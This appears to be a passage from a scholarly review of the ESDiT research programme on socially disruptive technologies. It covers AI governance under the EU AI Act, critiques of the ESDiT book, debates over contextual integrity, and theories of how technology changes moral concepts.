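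Their other example, generative AI, was a forecast. People who use a language model may get the blame for bad output but little credit for good output. As more jobs consist of prompting and supervising models, Hopster and Maas expect professionals to find it harder to claim achievements as their own, which may put pressure on employment law. Cheap AI art may also change how people value creativity, a concept that intellectual property law relies on. They recommend a public debate about the purpose of such laws before regulators decide how to apply them to AI. They call their own model an initial sketch and admit that it may need to account for differences between national legal systems, and for cases that are not clearly first-order or second-order.

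### A second scale for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It bans AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk and classes the rest as high, limited or minimal risk. In *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance*, Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues (2025) support the Act but think that a focus on risk misses many of AI's "soft impacts". These are changes in values, norms and practices that are hard to measure, have no single clear cause and may be neither plainly good nor plainly bad. Smartphones, for example, helped to change norms about when people should be available online. Hard impacts, such as pollution or injury, are easier to identify and count.

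Marchiori and colleagues doubt that the law can always regulate soft impacts, and they also consider other forms of governance, such as new institutions and public debate. They propose eight dimensions for deciding which applications need attention, building on Hopster's earlier criteria for comparing technologies.

| Dimension | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|
| Depth | How far does the technology affect deeply held beliefs, concepts, values, norms, institutions or basic human capacities? |
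| Breadth | How many areas of society does it affect, and how varied are they? |
| Valence | What emotional impact does it have, positive or negative? |
| Ethical significance | How far does it raise direct moral concerns? |
| Uncertainty | How unclear are its effects, and the standards for judging them? |
| Pace of change | How fast is the change, and how urgently must society respond? |
| Irreversibility | How likely are the effects to last and become locked in? |
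| Differential impact | How unequally does it affect different groups? |

The result is a position on a scale from minimally to maximally disruptive. An application can count as severely disruptive because of one severe effect or several milder ones that add up. A high position does not mean the application is bad.

Marchiori and colleagues illustrate the method with three uses of AI. Social scoring, which the Act bans, gets seven high scores, one medium and one low. That is nine scores for eight dimensions, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Recruitment, a high-risk use, gets five high scores, one medium and two low. The third use, assessment in higher education, gets moderate scores on several dimensions. Marchiori and colleagues conclude that it may deserve more public attention even though, in their account, the Act sets no compulsory rules for it.

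This last example is legally doubtful, because Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in education. A companion chatbot might have been a better example, since the Act mainly requires that users be told it is a machine.

Marchiori and colleagues say that the scores are speculative and that a real assessment would need rigorous empirical methods. But they also say that the comparison helps to explain why it is reasonable to regulate social scoring more strictly than recruitment. Speculative scores can only show what form such an explanation might take.

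A regulator could not base binding decisions on the method as it stands. It does not specify what evidence would justify a high score or how much each dimension should count. A high score for valence could mean that people love a product or that they are horrified by it. The dimensions also overlap, which the method's authors accept because they want a flexible aid to thinking. The overlap matters more if someone adds up the scores, because the same harm could count twice. Hiring software that disadvantages one group, for example, could score high on both ethical significance and differential impact. A company facing expensive legal duties would have good grounds to challenge the total.

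The method would be more useful earlier, to an advisory body deciding which applications to put up for public debate. For such a body, disagreement between assessors would be a reason to hold the debate. Marchiori and colleagues recommend a similar use, setting priorities where risks are unclear. To develop the method further, researchers would have to write criteria for each score and test whether independent assessors reach similar results.

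### Whether "artificial intelligence" is a defective concept

Hopster and Maas had already complained that AI is hard to define and covers techniques with quite different ethical features. Hopster's Dutch article *Is ARTIFICIËLE INTELLIGENTIE een defectief concept?* (2024) discusses four shortcomings of the concept and asks whether they make it defective. In *Conceptualising conceptual resilience* (2026), Marchiori and Sta. Maria cite the article for an example of a defective concept. In their summary, the concept has a tainted history, encourages unrealistic expectations, distorts value judgements and allows conceptual appropriation, which roughly means that a group can take the concept over for its own ends.

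In a related objection, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) writes that definitions of AI that do not focus on specific technologies tend to fail, partly because they rely on an idea of human intelligence that is poorly defined and has roots in race science.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Advertising can create unrealistic expectations under any name, and this complaint has weakened somewhat since 2024 as AI systems have become much more capable. A tainted history matters mainly if it still affects how people use the word. Distorted value judgements are a better reason to revise the concept, because someone who hears that a system is "intelligent" may trust it with decisions it hasn't been tested for. The term would be hard to replace now that it is in the title of a major European law. But policymakers can avoid some of the trouble by judging one application at a time,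 as Marchiori and colleagues do, because assessing recruitment software doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is.

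## How other philosophers have received and disputed the approach

Published reviews of the ESDiT book are hard to find. Ratan Sarkar, of Tezpur University in India, reviewed it for the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* in 2025. Much of the related debate took place in journal articles on two broader questions: whether a society's existing norms are a good standard for judging new technology, and whether technology changes morality through its effects on concepts. Several participants belong to ESDiT or have written with Hopster.

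### The book's execution

Sarkar (2025) calls the book a "landmark volume" in a review of the same title and recommends it for teaching. Sarkar particularly likes the division of conceptual disruptions into gaps, overlaps and misalignments, and attributes gaps to humanoid robots, overlaps to climate engineering and misalignments to social media.

Sarkar praises a more exact classification than the book provides. Hopster and colleagues find all three types in social robots alone. In a footnote, van de Poel and colleagues say that the robot case Sarkar calls a gap might instead be an overlap, if people are wrong to feel sympathy for robots.

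Sarkar also credits the typology to Hopster alone, although it is joint work with Löhr. Sarkar attributes the call for a "conceptual turn" in the ethics of technology to "Hopster's concluding chapter", but the phrase comes from a section of the opening chapter that van de Poel drafted. Of Sarkar's 20 page references, 16 fall within the introduction (pages 11 to 32), including all those for the chapters on robots and climate engineering and for the closing chapter. The journal received the review on 18 September 2025 and accepted it the next day, which left little time to check such details.

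These slips make Sarkar unreliable on who wrote what, but the complaints may still be right. The main complaint is that the book is Eurocentric. Most contributors work at Dutch universities, and Sarkar thinks the references to Ubuntu, Māori and Buddhist thought are more like supplements to the method than part of it.

Van de Poel and colleagues had already partly conceded this. They do not believe that the book is "immune to Eurocentrism", and they recommend two ways of reducing it. Philosophers can use experiences from another culture to judge how large a disruption is, as the book does with social media in Africa. They can also ask how a technology affects non-Western concepts. In Buddhism, for example, control over one's own thoughts is a basic moral issue, so technologies that change how people pay attention raise a question that Western ethicists have found hard to express.

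Asking about non-Western concepts is the more ambitious approach, because a philosopher can discuss African experiences of social media and still rely on Western ideas such as the public sphere. The chapter on robots takes this approach at some length, with Ubuntu arguments on both sides, so Sarkar's charge of superficiality is too harsh there. The charge is more justified against the theory in the closing chapter, where Hopster and colleagues define the three types of disruption without using any non-Western tradition and then bring in Ubuntu and Māori ideas as examples.

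Sarkar also wanted a better method for studying conceptual disruption empirically. Hopster and colleagues suggest analysing large collections of text and setting up "living labs", in which researchers, designers and other people with a stake in a technology study its effects while they develop it. But the chapter mentions these methods only briefly, as future research, and does not use them. Hopster and colleagues even write that the technologies in the book "(allegedly)" disrupt conceptual schemes. Sarkar is right that a better method is needed, and the lack of one is a serious weakness in a theory about what happens to people's concepts.

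Sarkar expects officials to find the book stimulating but hard to turn into rules. The book's closing chapter largely concedes this point. It recommends working with policymakers and describes the "politics of implementation", meaning how to get whole societies to adopt a revised concept, as an urgent topic for research. The later proposal for scoring uses of AI was more concrete.

Sven Ove Hansson of the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden also endorsed the book. On Open Book Publishers' page for it, he calls it original and accessible, and praises its "innovative treatment of the new notion of conceptual disruption". Hansson knew the subject and had co-written *Assessing socially disruptive technological change* (2010). His endorsement is promotional, however, and contains no criticism or detailed argument.

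### Existing norms as a standard for new technology

Hopster defines disruption without specifying whether it is good or bad, so anyone who uses the definition needs a separate standard for evaluating disruptions. Elizabeth O'Neill, a philosopher with ESDiT funding, proposed one in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022).

Nissenbaum views privacy as the appropriate flow of information, based on the idea of contextual integrity. Each setting, such as a hospital or a library, has its own norms about who may learn what. A patient expects a doctor to write down a diagnosis but not to send it to the patient's employer. A technology that changes where information goes is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting.

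O'Neill extended this from information to everything people value. In O'Neill's version, a setting has integrity to the extent that its norms and practices advance the ends that people in it share. Someone evaluating a technology asks which established norms it would disrupt, and then how the change would affect people's individual and shared ends. Breaking a norm may be good if the norm hindered those ends. Finally, the evaluator decides whether to accept the society's ends at all.

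The procedure favours caution. O'Neill thinks people should be careful about removing an old norm if they do not understand why it exists, because it may serve a purpose they have not noticed. Philosophers call this principle Chesterton's fence, after the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who said that nobody should take down a fence before finding out why it is there.

Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, welcomed the proposal. He said philosophers had written a lot about how technology changes norms but had not developed frameworks for judging those changes. He objected that some harmful technologies break no norms. Coal plants, for example, may have violated no social norm when companies first built them, because environmental damage was not yet a major concern. Digital technology can also give more power to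 people who already have too much, without breaking a norm. Social media raise a different problem because they mix friendship, work and public debate, so users do not know which setting's norms to follow.

He also objected to the conservatism. A norm may have lasted because it suits powerful people, and a new problem such as climate change may require new norms quickly, in which case changing too slowly is the greater danger. Finally, he doubted that "ends" could serve as the ultimate standard, because O'Neill uses the word for all of a person's evaluative attitudes, and some of those may be mistaken. As one alternative, he mentioned asking whether a technology supports important human capabilities, roughly what people are really able to do and be.

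In *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023), O'Neill accepted that some harmful technologies do not threaten contextual integrity. The evaluator can still reject them in the last step, which allows moral arguments that the society does not accept. Someone could oppose a coal plant because nature has value in itself, even in a society that cares only about industry and wealth. As for social media, O'Neill replied that a whole society can count as a setting, so an evaluator can ask whether mixing smaller settings harms the ends that the society's members share.

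This saves the procedure, but in the coal example the earlier steps reveal no problem, and the objection to the plant depends entirely on the evaluator's own belief about nature. An evaluator without that belief could go through the same steps and approve the plant. Contextual integrity is still useful for finding effects that people might overlook, but in this case it doesn't provide the standard for judging them.

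O'Neill's reply about conservatism is more convincing. The case for caution is stronger when a norm is old and weaker when people understand well what it does, and even a very old practice can be outweighed. O'Neill imagines an evaluator who approves of artificial wombs although they disrupt the norm that women have a special role in raising children. The evaluator might find that this norm hinders equality, that parents and children can bond in other ways, and that the technology greatly improves health.

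In response to van de Poel, O'Neill added that the case for caution also weakens as people's surroundings change. This point addresses climate change, but it also means that contextual integrity gives the least guidance about the technologies ESDiT studies, because they change those surroundings the most.

Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, goes further, though the paper's main target is Nissenbaum's original method for privacy. That method compares a technology with the norms and values of its setting. A socially disruptive technology unsettles those norms and values, and new ones take time to form, so Prégent concludes that the method can be used to evaluate such a technology only in retrospect.

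Borrowing norms from a similar setting does not solve the problem. Nissenbaum judged the tracking of web searches by the standards of libraries, which keep borrowers' records confidential, and found it objectionable. Prégent points out that newspapers and television also inform the public, but their norm is open access. An evaluator who compared web searches with these media could have approved the tracking. Choosing libraries does not settle the matter either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA Patriot Act gave the American government access to library records, and an evaluator who put security first could have treated that access as the prevailing norm.

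Prégent's examples show that the method can give opposite answers depending on who uses it. The argument about disruption is less secure, because it works only if a technology unsettles the purposes of a setting as well as its norms. If a machine changed many norms in a hospital but the hospital's purpose was still to heal patients, an evaluator could still use that purpose as a standard. Prégent admits having no threshold for how much disruption is too much, and calls the existing criteria for identifying socially disruptive technologies "rather vague", citing a 2021 paper by Hopster. Prégent thinks this vagueness matters in practice, because people have to know whether a technology is socially disruptive before they can choose a method for judging it. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren offered a new definition the following year.

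### Whether technology changes morality through concepts

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), John Danaher, of the University of Galway, and Henrik Skaug Sætra, of Østfold University College in Norway, try to list the main ways technology changes morality. They describe six mechanisms of three types. By moral change they mean changes in what people believe and do, whether or not what is really right also changes.

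| Type | What the technology changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The available options | Ventilators let doctors preserve organs after a patient's brain has stopped working |
| Decisions | The costs of a choice | Contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, and it became more acceptable |
| Relationships | Who or what people can have a relationship with | Robots may become companions |
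| Relationships | What people expect of one another | Smartphones and email created an expectation of quick replies |
| Relationships | The balance of power | Cheap cameras help citizens to expose police violence and governments to watch citizens |
| Perception | Information, mental models and metaphors | Ultrasound presents a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient |

A single technology can work through several of these mechanisms, and the changes it causes can lead to others. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that contraception reduced the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%. As sex outside marriage became more acceptable, some couples used no contraception or their contraception failed, and more children were born to unmarried parents. According to an analysis by Marina Adshade, this reduced the stigma of having a child outside marriage.

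The list has no separate place for concepts. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, offer what they call a "friendly amendment". They think concepts are involved in all six mechanisms, so they do not add concepts as a seventh. In their account, a technology first changes people's decisions, relationships or perceptions. People then interpret the change using moral concepts, and this interpretation helps determine which norms, rights and duties follow. They call concepts "second-order mediators" because concepts have their effect at this later stage.

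Danaher and Sætra disagree with Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink about whether the concept of brain death was mainly a result of the moral change that followed the ventilator or helped to produce it. Danaher and Sætra treat the ventilator as a new option that raised a new moral question, and they mention brain death as part of the outcome. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink place the concept earlier, because once doctors could describe a patient as brain-dead, they could justify switching off life support or removing organs without breaking the "dead donor rule", under which taking organs must not kill the donor.

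Their other example is reproductive autonomy, the idea that people have a right to make their own decisions about having children. It was already important in legal debates about abortion and contraception. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which first led to a birth in 1978, then made parenthood possible for many more people, including same-sex couples. In the 1990s, scholars such as John Robertson defended access to these technologies as part of reproductive autonomy. Several countries now protect it in law.

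Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink distinguish three claims about the role of concepts:

- **Weak:** concepts often mediate moral change, but some moral changes happen without them. People might simply come to expect quick replies to messages.
- **Moderate:** concepts mediate every moral change. The expectation of quick replies becomes a moral matter only when people apply a concept such as duty to it.
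- **Strong:** every moral change also requires a new or altered concept. If people apply ownership to objects in virtual worlds, for example, the concept of ownership itself changes.

They call the moderate claim plausible but do not fully defend any of the three.

The two medical examples support the weak claim. In both, people used a concept to argue for particular norms, and it affected the argument. It is harder to show that the norms would have been different without the concept. Without the concept of brain death, for instance, doctors might have allowed organ removal by making an exception to the dead donor rule. Comparing countries that had the same ventilators but adopted the concept at different times would provide better evidence.

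The moderate claim is about all moral change, so no number of examples could establish it. Whether it is true depends on what counts as moral. Suppose people start to resent colleagues who answer slowly, before anyone has spoken of a duty to reply. Danaher and Sætra would probably call this a moral change, since they treat blame and guilt as responses to broken expectations. A defender of the moderate claim could say that resentment already involves the concept of a duty, even if nobody uses the word. But if every moral reaction involves a concept by definition, the claim can have no counterexamples, and we learn little from it about how technology changes morality.

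The strong claim fits brain death much better than reproductive autonomy, because brain death was a new concept. IVF gave people new reasons to appeal to reproductive autonomy, but they may have been applying an old concept to a new case. Löhr raised the same issue about concepts and conceptions, and the two examples do not settle whether an old concept changes when people extend it.

Concepts can also prevent moral change. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink note that people might keep the traditional idea of a moral agent, which usually covers only humans, and refuse rights to intelligent robots on that basis. This is sensible, but it means that their model directs researchers to the concepts people use without predicting whether those concepts will speed up a moral change or stop it. The three philosophers suggest that institutions might play a similar mediating role, an idea they take from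 Hopster's work with Maas on technology and law.

### Later work and its ties to ESDiT

Some philosophers have moved from repairing disrupted concepts to asking how concepts could avoid disruption. Björn Lundgren, who co-wrote the book's closing chapter, argues that people can design stable concepts by making them abstract enough. In his example, a definition of information security that lists particular protections may go out of date, but one based on "appropriate access" can stay the same while people's views of what is appropriate change.

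Marchiori and Sta. Maria think stability is only one way for a concept to survive. They propose "conceptual resilience", the ability of a concept to keep serving its function under pressure, either by staying the same or by adapting. Resilience comes in degrees, and a concept that has never been challenged has not shown any. The concept of liability, for example, still serves to assign responsibility but applies to fewer cases since lawyers introduced strict liability, which does not require proof of intent or negligence.

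Marchiori and Sta. Maria's main comparison is between Plato and Confucius. For Plato, goodness has a single unchanging essence. Confucius described *ren*, or goodness, differently to different students. He told one who talked too much that it meant being hesitant to speak, and another that it meant caring for others. Marchiori and Sta. Maria argue that *ren* lasted because it was flexible. Half of their theory comes from a non-Western tradition. This is closer to what Sarkar wanted than most of the book's examples are.

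Marchiori and Sta. Maria say that *ren* remained the same concept because it continued to give moral guidance, but many different concepts do that. Without a more precise account of its function, it is hard to tell whether a concept has adapted or whether people have replaced it and kept the word. Resilience is also not always desirable, since a harmful concept may be very resilient. Marchiori and Sta. Maria leave open whether philosophers should try to make concepts more resilient.

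The book itself has had modest uptake. The University of Twente's research database lists 18 citations of the book and three of its opening chapter in Scopus, an index of academic publications. These counts may understate the book's influence, because philosophers who use the typology can cite Hopster and Löhr's article instead.

Much of the discussion has also come from people close to the programme. In a 2023 reply, O'Neill acknowledges funding from the same grant that paid for the book and declares membership of the same research programme as van de Poel. O'Neill had also written with Hopster about technology and moral revolutions. Marchiori and Sta. Maria both work at Delft, and Marchiori co-wrote the book's closing chapter. Utrecht University listed Lundgren among its contributors to the book. Hopster and Hillenbrink work at Utrecht and Twente, though their co-author Jon Rueda is at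 the Spanish National Research Council. Many of the critics are therefore colleagues, although a post at one of these universities does not prove that ESDiT paid for a particular article.

Danaher and Sætra, Sarkar, and Prégent are exceptions. Danaher and Sætra work outside the consortium, although Danaher has written with Hopster. Their article is a general survey rather than an assessment of ESDiT's theory. Sarkar reports no external funding. Prégent's university, Leiden, takes part in ESDiT, but a Canadian grant paid for the article.
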